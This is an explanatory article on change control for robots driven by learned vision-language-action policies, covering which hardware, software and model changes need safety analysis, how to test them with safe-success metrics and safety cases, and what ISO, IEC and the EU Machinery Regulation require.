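# Change control for robots that run on learned models: which changes matter for safety and how to test them

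## What a learned robot is made of and what change control means

Most industrial robots repeat motions that an engineer programmed. Others now run on a learned policy, a trained model that turns sensor readings into robot actions. Such a robot can behave differently after someone retrains the model, replaces a camera or updates the software in a motor. Change control is the procedure an organisation follows to propose, analyse, test, approve and record a change to a system before using it. Engineers disagree about which changes to a learned robot need a safety analysis, how to test the changed robot against the old one, and what to record so that anyone can later tell exactly what was running.

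Consider as an example an imaginary warehouse arm with six joints. It stands beside a conveyor, lifts boxes of up to 5 kg with a suction gripper, and sets them on the belt. People restock shelves a few steps away. One camera is mounted on an overhead frame, pointing down, and another is mounted on the wrist. A laser scanner near the floor detects people's legs. The arm slows when someone approaches and stops when they come too close.

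Robots much like this one are already in commercial use. *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Warsaw firm Nomagic had deployed a vision-language-action model (VLA) in customers' warehouses. A VLA is a learned policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. The company said its robots then stopped to wait for human help about half as often.

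### From the camera to the motor

The signal starts at a camera and its lens. The image that reaches the policy depends on the camera's resolution, focus, exposure and position. *StairVLA* (2026), a paper on generating robot actions in stages, describes a typical small research set-up, with one fixed camera above the arm and another on the wrist. Both deliver images of 640 by 480 pixels.

Next is calibration, the measured numbers that relate sensor readings to the physical world, such as the lens's focal length and the camera's position relative to the arm. A program can use them to convert the pixel position of a box corner into a point in space. A policy that maps images directly to actions may never read these numbers, but it still depends on the geometry they describe, because its training images showed boxes from particular viewpoints. Each robot needs its own values. Shanghai AI Laboratory's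 *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph on robots and other machines that act on the physical world, warns against copying calibration between machines merely because their parts have the same names.

Preprocessing software then crops and resizes each image, rescales its colours and sends it to the learned policy with the instruction and the current joint angles. *VoxelSBFL* (2026) describes a VLA as having encoders that turn images and words into internal representations, and an action decoder that turns those representations into commands.

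The commands usually leave the network as normalised numbers, which another piece of software has to translate into centimetres and degrees. Tai (2026), in *Same Weights, Different Robot*, examined this step. A common method stores a low and a high value for each direction of movement, the 1st and 99th percentiles in the training data, and computes:

action = low + output × (high − low)

Suppose the sideways steps in the training data ran from −2 cm to +2 cm. An output of 0.75 then means a step of 1 cm. If someone loads the record of a sibling dataset by mistake, with a range of −5 cm to +5 cm, the same output means 2.5 cm, so two robots with identical weights can move differently. Tai replayed recorded demonstrations in LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, first with the right record and then with a wrong but plausible one. Success fell from 28 of 28 to 2 of 28. These replays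 ran without feedback, and a live policy might correct part of its error, so the size of the drop may not carry over to a working robot.

Zhang and Deng (2026) report in *Neuro Inspired Robotics* that a VLA needs 50 to 300 milliseconds for one pass from image to output. The joints expect a new target at least 50 times a second, so the policy outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions that typically covers half a second to two seconds. The robot can execute one chunk while the computer works on the next. It executes each chunk without using new images, so if a box slips partway through, the policy cannot respond until the next chunk.

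Some of these timing settings are chosen in training and others at deployment. For the VLA in *Rho* (2026), the training recipe sets the control rate (how many commands the robot executes per second) and the length of the predicted chunk. Whoever deploys the robot chooses how much of each chunk to execute before requesting a new one, and can thereby change how quickly the arm reacts without changing the model's weights.

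The low-level controller receives each target position and calculates how hard to push. In Zhang and Deng's account, a joint servo running up to 1,000 times a second compares the target with the joint's actual position and velocity, then multiplies the errors by fixed numbers called gains to get a torque. Faster loops in the firmware, the program built into the motor electronics, turn that torque into current. A target is therefore correct only under the gains that the policy was trained with. The servo also pushes harder as the error grows, whether against a box or an obstacle, until something yields or a limit trips. Engineers often add their own limits at this stage. *StairVLA* limited each step to 5 cm and 0.20 radians (about 11 degrees), and each joint to 25 degrees per second.

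The last part of the chain is the arm with its payload, which is everything it carries, including the gripper. Universal Robots' *How to change payload and center of gravity settings using URScript* explains that the company's arms rely on a weight and centre of gravity entered by the user to control the joint motors. Wrong values can cause incorrect movements, protective stops and unsafe operation. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of how to justify trust in learned robots, treats tools and payloads as part of the robot's body because they change its inertia, reach, braking distance and contact pressure.

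The independent safety layer runs beside this chain and consists of safety functions that operate separately from the learned policy and can override it. A safety function is one whose failure directly raises the risk of harm, such as an emergency stop or a monitored speed limit. In the warehouse, the layer is made up of the floor scanner, the stop buttons and a safety controller that can limit or halt the motors. One of its main settings is the distance at which an approaching person triggers a stop. Making the layer independent takes some engineering. Two programs on the same computer share a power supply and an operating system, so, as *Physical AI* points out, a single fault can disable both. Robot makers also protect the safety settings. The *UR5 User Manual*, for a widely used small arm, describes a separate password lock for the safety configuration and a checksum, a short code that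 changes when the settings do.

Four parties usually make the changes. The model developer trains the policy, the robot maker builds the arm and its electronics, the integrator assembles the complete installation for a customer, and the site technician keeps it running. The international safety standard for industrial robots has a similar division. Part 1 covers the robot as partly completed machinery, and Part 2 covers its integration into a complete system (ISO, 2025).

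| Part | What can change | Who usually changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and lens | Model, position, focus, exposure | Integrator, site technician |
| Calibration | Measured focal length, camera and tool positions | Integrator, site technician |
| Preprocessing and action scaling | Cropping, image size, colour, scaling record | Model developer, integrator |
| Learned policy | Weights, training data, numerical precision | Model developer |
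| Action chunk | Control rate, chunk length, share executed | Model developer, integrator |
| Low-level controller | Gains, speed and step limits | Robot maker, integrator |
| Motor firmware | Program version | Robot maker |
| Arm and payload | Gripper, box weight, payload setting, wear | Integrator, site technician |
| Independent safety layer | Stop distances, speed limits, scanner zones | Robot maker, integrator |

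No single party sees every kind of change in the table. A technician may remount the overhead camera the same night the model developer sends out new weights. Nomagic (2026) advertises that its new VLA models "integrate automatically into the fleet", which is convenient for the customer but makes it more important that someone knows what else has changed.

### Why a learned policy resists ordinary change control

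When a developer proposes a change to ordinary software, a tool shows the lines that differ between the old and new versions. Reviewers read those lines to work out which safety claims, assumptions and tests the change affects, which is called impact analysis. A regression is something the old version did correctly or safely and the new version does not. To find regressions, the team repeats earlier tests, called regression tests, after the change. If the results are good enough, the team approves a release, which is a fixed configuration that it may put into service.

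Some parts of a robot fit this procedure well. Suppose the integrator gives the warehouse arm a gripper that weighs 1 kg more. An impact analysis would identify three things to test: whether the arm still stops within the distance used to configure the scanner, whether the payload setting is right, and whether the new gripper blocks part of the wrist camera's view.

A reviewer can learn much less from new weights. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) argues that release engineering assumes a component whose behaviour people can specify, test on a fixed input and compare between versions. A retrained policy comes with no list of what changed, and a reviewer cannot tell from the difference between the old and new weights whether the arm will now reach over a person's shoulder. The training method doesn't reliably predict how well a policy will perform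 either. When Qin and colleagues trained policies for a long simulated task with one method and varied only the random seed, peak success ranged from 23.3% to 73.3%.

Correctness is also statistical. The warehouse arm might pick 93 boxes out of 100 on Monday and 95 on Tuesday with nothing changed, so a single pick proves little, especially if it succeeds. Qin and colleagues built an automatic gate that compared new versions with the one in use. It rejected all twelve versions that they had deliberately made worse, but it also rejected 22.5% of the sound ones. Averages can also hide regressions. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on learned models that predict how a scene will evolve, describes how a revision can break some tests and repair others while total accuracy barely changes. In one comparison, 11 test results changed, and 8 of those switched between correct in every configuration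 and wrong in every configuration.

Replaying recorded data is only a partial test of a changed policy. A software team can run a new version on recorded inputs and compare its outputs with the old version's, but a robot's actions determine what its cameras see next. If the new policy moves the arm 3 cm further left, the recording no longer shows what the cameras would have seen. *Physical AI* concludes that replay helps to diagnose failures but cannot establish how a changed policy would perform when its own actions affect what it sees. Testing that requires a simulator or the real robot.

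A learned robot also depends on the fit between its policy and one particular camera, timing and body. The robot can regress even if its weights don't change, because the wrist camera has slipped in its mount or new firmware responds to commands more slowly. For this reason, *Physical AI* treats a release as a bundle that includes weights, preprocessing, controller settings, firmware and calibration, and says that "the validated unit is the compatible configuration."

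Much of the bookkeeping used for ordinary software still works for learned robots. *ZEST* (2026), a paper on athletic robot movement, describes a registry that stores each checkpoint (a saved set of a model's weights) with its configuration. An automated process uses that record to set up the controller in a simulator that mirrors the robot's own software, then deploys the policy to the hardware in the same way. This removes manual set-up errors but doesn't show whether the new policy is safer than the old one.

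### Failing at the task and failing at safety

A robot can drop a box harmlessly, and it can also deliver a box perfectly after swinging it past someone's face. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* separates the two questions and gets four possible outcomes for a trial, which is one attempt by the robot at a task:

- **Safe success:** the arm puts the box on the belt and breaks no safety constraint.
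- **Unsafe success:** the box arrives, but on the way the arm moves too fast near a person or presses too hard on something.
- **Safe failure:** the arm gives up or stops, and nobody is at risk.
- **Unsafe failure:** the arm throws the box into the aisle.

The survey's main measure is the safe-success rate:

safe-success rate = trials completed without an unacceptable violation ÷ all trials

The team has to decide what is unacceptable for its application before testing. Invented results for two versions of the warehouse policy, with 100 trials each, show why all four counts are worth keeping.

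| Outcome | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 80 | 78 |
| Unsafe success | 5 | 14 |
| Safe failure | 14 | 7 |
| Unsafe failure | 1 | 1 |
| Task success | 85% | 92% |
| Safe-success rate | 80% | 78% |

The new version looks clearly better on task success. Its safe-success rate is two points lower, which could easily be due to chance. But unsafe trials rose from 6 to 15, because the new policy keeps going where the old one would have stopped. The safe-success rate doesn't distinguish safe failures from unsafe trials, or a brief excess of speed from a blow to the head. The survey therefore recommends that evaluators also report each outcome separately and the severity of violations.

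Unsafe successes occur often in tests. In *MANIGUARD* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, each fine-tuned policy (one trained further on the tasks) violated the safety specification in between 6% and 21% of its successful trials. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) compared 24 policies in simulation and found that they ranked differently by success than by safety. A small pilot on a real arm also produced unsafe successes.

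Counting violations alone is no better, since a robot that does nothing commits none. Among the policies that *MANIGUARD* tested without further training, between half and four-fifths of the apparent safety came from trials in which the robot never engaged an object. Qin and colleagues built a software shield that cut violations by 98% to 100% on five of six simulated tasks, but it did so by discarding the policy's actions, so the robot completed nothing. Nomagic's figure, a halving of stalls, does not show how many of the completed picks were unsafe, and a robot that stalls and calls for help has often failed safely.

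People who accept these distinctions still disagree about which changes to examine. Some think every change that could alter the robot's behaviour needs an impact analysis before the robot goes back to work. Others think a change matters for safety only if it affects the safety functions, because an independent layer will slow or stop the arm whatever the policy outputs. A third group puts less weight on the kind of change and would base the decision to put the new version into service on tests with thresholds agreed in advance.

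## The view that every change able to alter behaviour needs impact analysis

The argument for this view is that safety evidence applies to the system as it was tested. Suppose that, before the warehouse arm went into service, the integrator measured how quickly it stops with a full load and supervised 500 picks. Those results describe an arm with a particular gripper, set of model weights, camera position and firmware version. If someone changes one of these, the results may still hold, but anyone who wants to keep using them has to give a reason for thinking they do.

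*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review of safety in robot manipulation, states that a full safety claim has to specify the robot's body, gripper, sensors, action format, workspace and types of object. Tai sets a stricter test of sameness, under which two deployments run the same policy only if they would issue the same physical actions, with the same probabilities, after every possible sequence of observations. Robots with identical weights can fail that test, as in the case of the mismatched scaling record.

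People are also poor at judging on sight whether a change is harmless. Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, which drew on discussions with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce, reports that changes that look innocuous can undermine a safety argument. One of its examples is a warning buzzer in British train cabs. The safety argument depends on drivers acting on the buzzer, but a driver who hears it too often may learn to cancel it without thinking, even though nothing on the train has changed. The effects of a change are even harder to predict in learned models. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues' *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2023) warns that developers may be unable to foresee how even a small change in training data will affect a model.

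This view extends a rule from ordinary safety engineering to the learned policy and to everything that feeds it or carries out its commands. Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk (2016), in *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software*, quote the rule from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics and software. When a modification concerns an earlier phase of development, an impact analysis must determine which software modules it affects and which safety activities the team has to repeat.

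### The 2026 list and its two levels of testing

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* has a list of relevant changes written for learned robots:

- fine-tuning or replacing the model, or letting it adapt during use
- updates to the controller, firmware, connecting software or other software it relies on
- sensor replacement or recalibration
- new tools, payloads, mechanical parts or workspaces
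- network, cloud-service or cybersecurity changes
- new tasks, users, ways of interacting or rules about who may authorise what
- incidents, newly discovered hazards and wider operating conditions

Each safety-relevant change gets an impact analysis under the survey's rule. A minor change may then need only targeted regression tests. A change to the robot's body, core behaviour or physical authority (what it may do in the world), or to people's exposure to hazards, may require re-evaluating the whole system. A better average benchmark score is not enough reason to deploy an update.

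The survey doesn't define "minor" or "safety-relevant". Someone has to look at a change before deciding that it isn't safety-relevant, so in practice the rule requires at least a brief look at every change on the list.

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposal for evaluating AI systems in general, offers a finer scale. Each piece of evidence comes with a list of the components it depends on and how heavily. The response to a change then depends on both its size and that dependence:

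| Evidence depends on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Moderately | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means that a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means that nobody may use the evidence for a new decision until the test has been rerun. On the warehouse arm, a measurement of stopping time depends critically on the weight of the gripper and hardly at all on the overhead lens. If the evidence has no list of dependencies, any change larger than a patch triggers a retest. Srivastava has not tried the scheme on a real system, and the scheme does not model how small changes add up. Ten 2 mm nudges to a camera mount could each pass as a patch and together move the camera 2 cm. Srivastava suggests limiting cumulative change.

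### What each kind of change can break

The table applies the view to the warehouse arm.

| What changes | Assumption it can break | How it can change unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The policy behaves as it did in the safety tests | A supplier updates a remotely hosted model |
| Data mix | Training covers this site's boxes, and the action scaling still fits | A developer adds a dataset with larger movements |
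| Calibration | Measured joint and camera positions match the real ones | A joint sensor drifts off zero as it wears |
| Camera hardware | Images resemble those in training | A technician fits a spare with a slightly different lens |
| Control rate | Commands reach the arm at the pace used in training | An overloaded computer starts to skip commands |
| Controller gains | The arm follows targets as before and stays stable | Someone retunes a joint to cure a vibration |
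| Firmware | The motors respond and brake as they did when tested | A replacement joint arrives with a newer version |
| Payload and tool | Reach, grip and stopping time match the safety calculation | The customer starts packing heavier boxes |
| Prompts and task limits | The robot attempts only tasks that someone has assessed | A supervisor rewords an instruction |
| Compute and libraries | The same image gives the same action, equally fast | An automatic update replaces a numerical library |

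The first row matters when a robot relies on someone else's model. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that suppliers may update such models without notice, so the system's owner cannot freeze the configuration that passed the tests.

Changing the data mix can also change how actions are scaled, which is easy to miss. *VLA Foundry* (2026), which describes software for training VLAs, includes a scaling method based on the smallest and largest action values. When a developer combines datasets, the software takes the lowest minimum and the highest maximum, so one dataset with larger movements widens the whole range. A policy retrained on the new range can learn to use it, but an older checkpoint loaded with that range will move too far. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that learn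 from their own experience, describes a related result from a method named FAN. Updating the scaling statistics between tasks shifted the coordinates that training and execution share. Freezing the statistics after a short calibration gave the best average score across four series of real tasks.

Wear can change a robot without anyone deciding to change it. *Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment* (2026) models two such faults. If a joint controller is biased, the arm misses its target and its sensors show the error. If a joint sensor's zero point has shifted, the reading shifts with the movement, so the arm can be two degrees off while its log shows no error. An impact analysis that starts only when someone files a change request would miss both faults.

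Software teams also lose track of what their test results depend on. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) replayed the history of 714 public data-processing projects. In about one saved change in thirty, a project reused an earlier result even though the code or settings behind it had changed, and nearly a third of the projects did this at least once. Most of these code or settings changes were harmless, but a minority altered what the reused step computed. A robot team that stores and reuses its test results could make the same mistake, although these were not robot projects.

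### How the York method traces a change

The University of York's work on this problem centres on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Kelly and McDermid draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower supporting claims below it, and test results and analyses at the bottom. Each assumption is attached to the claims that depend on it. An engineer can then trace a change from the component to the assumptions about it, to the safety claims that rely on those assumptions, and to the tests that could re-establish those claims.

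Doubt spreads through the tree by fixed rules. If a test result becomes doubtful, so does every claim above it that rests on that result. If an assumption becomes doubtful, so do the claim it belongs to and all the narrower claims and evidence beneath that claim. These rules mark everything the change could affect, which is usually more than it does affect. An engineer then reviews the marked items, dismisses those the change does not affect and writes down why. Kelly and McDermid recommend recording these "no-impact" decisions because a wrong one can hide the consequences of a change.

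The worked example is a nuclear reactor's control system, which must respond within 5 seconds. An analysis of its code gives a worst case of 2.7 seconds, but engineers then discover a flaw in the analysis tool. This casts doubt on the 2.7-second claim and, in turn, on the 5-second claim. The 5-second claim still stands because a separate test also supports it, with time to spare. The engineers rerun the analysis with a corrected tool. If the new worst case is 2.9 seconds, they update the 2.7-second claim and leave the 5-second claim unchanged.

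Picardi and colleagues adapted this kind of reasoning to retrained models. York had a six-stage procedure, AMLAS, for building the safety case of a machine-learning component, and standard practice was to repeat all six stages after retraining. Their alternative, transfer assurance, repeats only the parts that the change affects. It starts when developers write the original safety case and turn its assumptions into monitors. If a speech recogniser learned from adult voices, for instance, a monitor should detect when a child is speaking. A change analysis begins when a monitor raises an alarm or a developer wants to improve the model. People rather than software judge the impact and record their reasoning in a report. They may restrict how the system operates, which can avoid retraining.

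If they do retrain, they try to limit how much of the model changes. Transfer learning keeps some layers of a neural network fixed and trains the others on new data, and they hope to keep the evidence about the fixed part. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no strategy yet for partly re-assuring a model that learns in increments. In the warehouse, retraining only the last layers of the policy can still alter the arm's movement for any image, so nobody can say which of the 500 supervised picks remain informative. This makes the York method much less useful for new weights than for a new gripper.

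### A replaced gripper, step by step

Suppose the integrator replaces the worn-out suction gripper with a different model. The figures here are invented. The new gripper weighs 2 kg instead of 1 kg, is 6 cm longer, and has softer suction cups and a wider housing that blocks a strip of the wrist camera's view.

The integrator first lists these physical differences, then looks for every assumption in the safety case that mentions the gripper or depends on its weight, shape or grip. They then trace each assumption to a claim and make a decision about each claim.

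| Difference | Assumption in doubt | Safety claim | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg heavier | The loaded arm stops in 0.40 s | The arm is still before a person can touch it | Measure stopping time with a 5 kg box |
| 1 kg heavier | The total load is within the arm's 10 kg rating | The joints can hold the load | No test: 5 + 2 = 7 kg |
| New weight and balance | The payload setting is correct | The arm moves as commanded | Enter new values and check them with a slow movement |
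| 6 cm longer | The edge of the arm's reach is where the scanner settings place it | The arm is still before a person can touch it | Recalculate the distance |
| 6 cm longer | The policy stops the gripper at the top of the box | The arm doesn't press too hard | Update the tool length and repeat the contact-force test |
| Softer cups | Suction holds a 5 kg box during a sudden stop | No box falls into the aisle | Stop the arm at full speed with a full load |
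| Wider housing | The wrist camera sees what it saw in training | The policy keeps to safe paths | Repeat the pick trials |
| None | The stop buttons cut power to the motors | A person can always stop the arm | No test: the gripper is not part of that circuit |

Two rows concern the same claim, so the integrator has to consider them together. The scanner must trigger a stop while the person is still far enough away:

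distance = walking speed × (detection time + stopping time) + allowance

The allowance, 1.00 m here, covers an outstretched arm and scanner error. For a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a detection time of 0.10 s and a stopping time of 0.40 s, the required distance with the old gripper was 1.6 × (0.10 + 0.40) + 1.00 = 1.80 m. The integrator had set the scanner to 1.90 m, which left 10 cm to spare. With the new gripper, the measured stopping time is 0.45 s, and the required distance rises to 1.88 m. The longer tool also brings the arm 6 cm closer to the aisle, which raises the required distance to 1.94 m. Either effect alone would have fitted within the spare 10 cm, but together they leave the scanner setting 4 cm too short.

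The integrator raises the setting to 2.05 m. This repair is also a change, and Kelly and McDermid would have the integrator trace it in the same way. With a larger zone, people restocking shelves will stop the arm more often, sometimes while it is holding up a box. In *2.6 Handling change during operation*, Fogliazza, Calegari and colleagues describe trials of a manufacturing robot in which the most dangerous situations arose during and after emergency stops, for example when the robot halted with a load in an area where a person might be. The suction test should therefore also check how long the cups can hold a box while the arm stands still.

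The pick trials are the least certain part because no calculation can predict how the policy will react to a missing strip of the image. The integrator has to run the policy and count safe and unsafe outcomes. *Physical AI* recommends running these tests with the updated policy, monitor and fallback together, because a change to one can make it work less well with the others. If the arm now swings wide or hits boxes, the integrator may ask for a retrained policy, whose new weights require another analysis.

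### Cost and formality

The main objection is that impact analysis takes too much time to do for every change, and that people who have to do it anyway will do it without thinking. Borg and colleagues interviewed 14 engineers at a company that makes safety-critical control systems, where developers answer twelve questions about each change. The engineers spent one to two hours on an analysis about once a week, or 50 to 100 hours a year. One described some of the analyses as "just worthless stuff, done for the process". Another had seen newcomers fill in the form just to move the work along. The general difficulty the engineers mentioned most often was understanding why the analysis was worth doing.

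A robot fleet could produce far more changes. If 200 arms each undergo one change a week and each analysis takes an hour and a half, the analyses require 300 hours of work a week, the equivalent of seven to eight full-time jobs. The tracing methods add to this work. *Safety Case Maintenance*, a review of the research, found that these methods flag more of a safety case than a change affects, and that companies still do the work by hand, with errors and at high cost. A form filled in without thought can be worse than no form, because people may take it as evidence that the change was analysed.

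Defenders of the view reply that an analysis can be brief and end in "no test needed", as in two rows of the gripper table. Eight of Borg's interviewees said their quickest analyses took half an hour or less, and engineers could reuse parts of an analysis when they made the same correction in several versions. An operator that sends identical firmware to 200 identical arms needs one main analysis and a check for local differences.

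Software can also shorten the search for affected assumptions. In *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022) built a prototype for a factory vehicle that brakes when its camera detects an obstacle. They labelled each assumption by subject and wrote some as formulas, so that a program could find and recheck those affected by a change. If the camera system starts to process more images per second, the vehicle stops in a shorter distance, so the braking claim still holds. The engineer updates one stored number and closes the task. They add that gaps in the argument may still justify repeating some tests.

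This reply works well for hardware and settings that people understand. It works less well for new weights, where the analysis is short only because it nearly always leads to another full round of policy tests, so the work shifts from paperwork to testing on the robot. A short analysis also depends on a complete list of dependencies. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* found that deriving code dependencies automatically removed most of the outdated results, while the share of steps that had to run rose by only about 1.8 percentage points. Such a tool would not detect physical dependencies, such as a new shelf light reflecting off the conveyor into the overhead camera.

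Senior engineers in Borg's study tended to value the analyses more than juniors did, and one recalled many fixes that had introduced new bugs. This testimony comes from one company, and the study did not measure whether the analyses prevented accidents. Fogliazza and colleagues provide some evidence against the view. Conservative safety rules in their robot's controller protected the operator even in conditions that nobody had analysed, but they caused frequent interruptions. If such rules protect people equally well from a learned policy, a company could skip much of the impact analysis without putting anyone at greater risk.

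## The view that only changes reaching the safety functions count

Machine-safety engineers protected people with fixed limits long before robots learned from data. Under this approach, a company limits a robot's speed, its force and the space it can move in, so that people stay safe whatever its program commands. The company strictly controls changes to those limits and to the equipment that enforces them, and lets the rest of the software change freely.

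The scanner calculation for the warehouse arm shows the appeal of this view, because it doesn't depend on the policy's weights. The integrator measures the worst-case stopping time, with the arm stretched out, moving at its speed limit and holding its heaviest box. The arm stops sooner if it is moving more slowly or is less extended. One measurement therefore covers any weights the developer might load, even badly trained ones, as long as the safety controller enforces the speed limit and stops the motors when the scanner detects someone.

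Safety functions also suit ordinary change control much better than a policy does. A scanner zone is defined by a few numbers. An engineer can write down what should happen when a person crosses its edge, then walk across it and time how long the robot takes to stop.

This view also saves a lot of work. If only one change in fifty affects a safety function, the 300 hours of analysis a week for 200 arms fall to 6. Checking whether each change affects a safety function would add about 17 hours, at five minutes per change.

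This argument covers only the harms that the safety layer's limits can prevent, and it assumes that the layer keeps the robot within those limits whatever a new policy commands.

### What the standards require

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the industrial-robot standard, requires safety functions such as emergency stops, protective stops (which halt the robot when a person comes too close) and monitored limits on speed and position. It is more explicit than the 2011 edition about how reliable these functions must be. It also includes guidance, previously in a separate document, on robots that work next to people.

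Designers often measure that reliability with ISO 13849-1, whose latest edition dates from 2023. The standard grades safety functions from performance level a to e by how often they may fail dangerously. At level d, which is common for robots, the limit is one dangerous failure in a million hours of operation, or about 114 years. Designers usually reach it with two channels, so that a single fault doesn't disable the stop. The program that controls the arm's movements gets no grade, because nobody relies on it for protection.

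When somebody modifies a safety program, ISO 13849-1 requires the company to do an impact analysis and repeat the affected development steps. The company also has to control who may make such changes and keep a history of them. Safety settings need similar protection.

The general standard, IEC 61508 (second edition 2010; IEC has been preparing a third), has a more detailed procedure. A modification starts with a written request that describes the change, the reason for it and the hazards it could affect. The team then analyses the change's impact, returns to the earliest development phase affected and repeats the work from there. The amount of checking depends on the safety integrity level, which runs from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. Performance level d corresponds roughly to safety integrity level 2.

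| Check after a software change | Level 1 | Level 2 | Levels 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-verify the changed module | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Re-verify the affected modules | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Revalidate the whole system | No recommendation | Recommended | Highly recommended |

A team that skips a highly recommended step has to justify the decision in writing.

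This procedure applies to safety-related software, and IEC 61508 limits how narrowly a company can define that category. If one computer runs both safety functions and other functions, all its software counts as safety-related unless the designers can show that a failure in the other functions cannot disturb the safety functions. If the integrator moved the scanner's stop logic onto the computer that runs the VLA, each new set of weights could need the full procedure. A company can therefore change the policy without the full procedure only if someone has shown that the policy is separate from the safety functions and later changes have kept it separate.

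### AI inside, near and outside a safety function

These standards predate learned policies or give them little attention. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on AI and functional safety, fills part of the gap by classifying AI according to its relation to a safety function. The report offers only guidance, but ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, TS 22440, to turn it into requirements.

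| Usage level | Where the AI is | Example in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| A | In the safety-related system while it runs | A neural network that detects people and stops the arm |
| B | In the tools that engineers use to develop the safety system | A model that proposes test cases for the safety controller |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A picking policy whose movements cause more protective stops |
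| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A label reader on a separate computer with no link to the arm |

TR 5469 also addresses whether existing safety methods can handle the AI technology itself. These methods may be enough for a small, transparent model, but a large neural network needs extra measures or may have no accepted method. This matters most at level A, where people's safety depends directly on the model.

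Supporters of the safety-function view would like the picking policy to be at level D. It usually belongs at level C because it affects how often the safety functions have to act. Suppose each protective stop opens a contactor, a heavy-duty switch that cuts power to the motors. Its maker gives a figure called B10d, the number of operations by which 10% of such parts will have failed dangerously. ISO 13849-1 uses this to calculate when to replace the part:

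replacement time = B10d ÷ operations per year

Suppose a contactor has an invented B10d of 1.3 million operations. If the old policy causes 10 stops an hour over 4,000 working hours a year, the contactor makes 40,000 operations a year and can stay in place for 32.5 years. A new policy that swings the arm nearer the aisle might cause 30 stops an hour. The replacement time would then fall to 10.8 years, well below the 20 years that designers commonly assume for a safety system. A number in the safety function's reliability calculation would now be wrong, even though nobody had edited the function. Counting the stops before and after an update would reveal this and takes little effort.

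### The European test for a substantial modification

European law draws a similar line between changes. The EU's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for machines sold or put into service in the EU. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from the French workplace-safety organisation EUROGIP. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) says machinery that reaches the market before then must comply with the old directive.

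Under the directive, a "substantial modification" could require a new CE mark, the maker's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* explains that it gave little guidance on which changes counted, so manufacturers, integrators and safety consultants had to judge for themselves. The new regulation has a definition. A modification is substantial if it meets all of these conditions:

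- Someone makes it, by physical or digital means, after the machine has gone on the market or into service.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It makes further protection necessary: either guards or protective devices that require changes to the existing safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

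Anyone who makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. They have to assess the modified machine against the regulation and declare on their sole responsibility that it complies. If the machine is one of several working together, they don't have to repeat tests on the unaffected ones. Repairs and maintenance that leave compliance intact are not substantial modifications, and consumers who modify their own machines for their own use are exempt. Importers and distributors take on the manufacturer's duties if they modify a product in any way that might affect its compliance, even if the change needs no new guard.

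The last condition makes the test narrow. Suppose a change causes the arm to drop boxes near the aisle, and a plain fence bolted to the floor would protect people. The risk has increased, but the fence doesn't require changing the safety control system, so the modification is probably not substantial. The definition determines when someone must reassess a machine as its manufacturer. It is a poor guide to which changes can hurt people. Employers have separate duties under workplace law to keep equipment safe.

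The second condition gives manufacturers a reason to plan updates in advance. Under the regulation, the original risk assessment should cover software updates that the manufacturer already foresees. If the integrator that sells the complete warehouse installation has planned and assessed a certain kind of retraining, an update within that plan isn't a substantial modification, which gives manufacturers one legal route to having changes approved in advance.

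The European Union's rules for safety settings are stricter. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may alter settings or rules if doing so could create a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. "Operator" here includes people who install, adjust, maintain or repair the machine, so the rule covers site technicians. The control system must also be able to keep a log of interventions and new safety software versions for five years after each upload.

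The standard that gives technical detail on some of these duties is still a draft. *Safety of machinery* (2026), from the European standards body CENELEC, covers how to protect safety-relevant hardware interfaces, software and data from accidental or deliberate corruption. The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) give October 2026 as the target for publication, only three months before the regulation applies.

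### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

The regulation can require outside approval when machine learning performs a safety function. Manufacturers must involve a notified body, an independent assessor appointed by a member state, for safety components and built-in systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". Manufacturers of other devices that detect people, and of other safety controllers, can assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The EU accepts these standards as evidence of compliance.

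The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) limits the assessment to the system built into the machine. It also notes that a type-examination certificate, which approves a design, lasts at most five years. A policy that only picks boxes doesn't need this approval, since it performs no safety function.

The regulation is much less clear about person detectors whose weights stay fixed after training, because it doesn't define "self-evolving". Most models in use have fixed weights.

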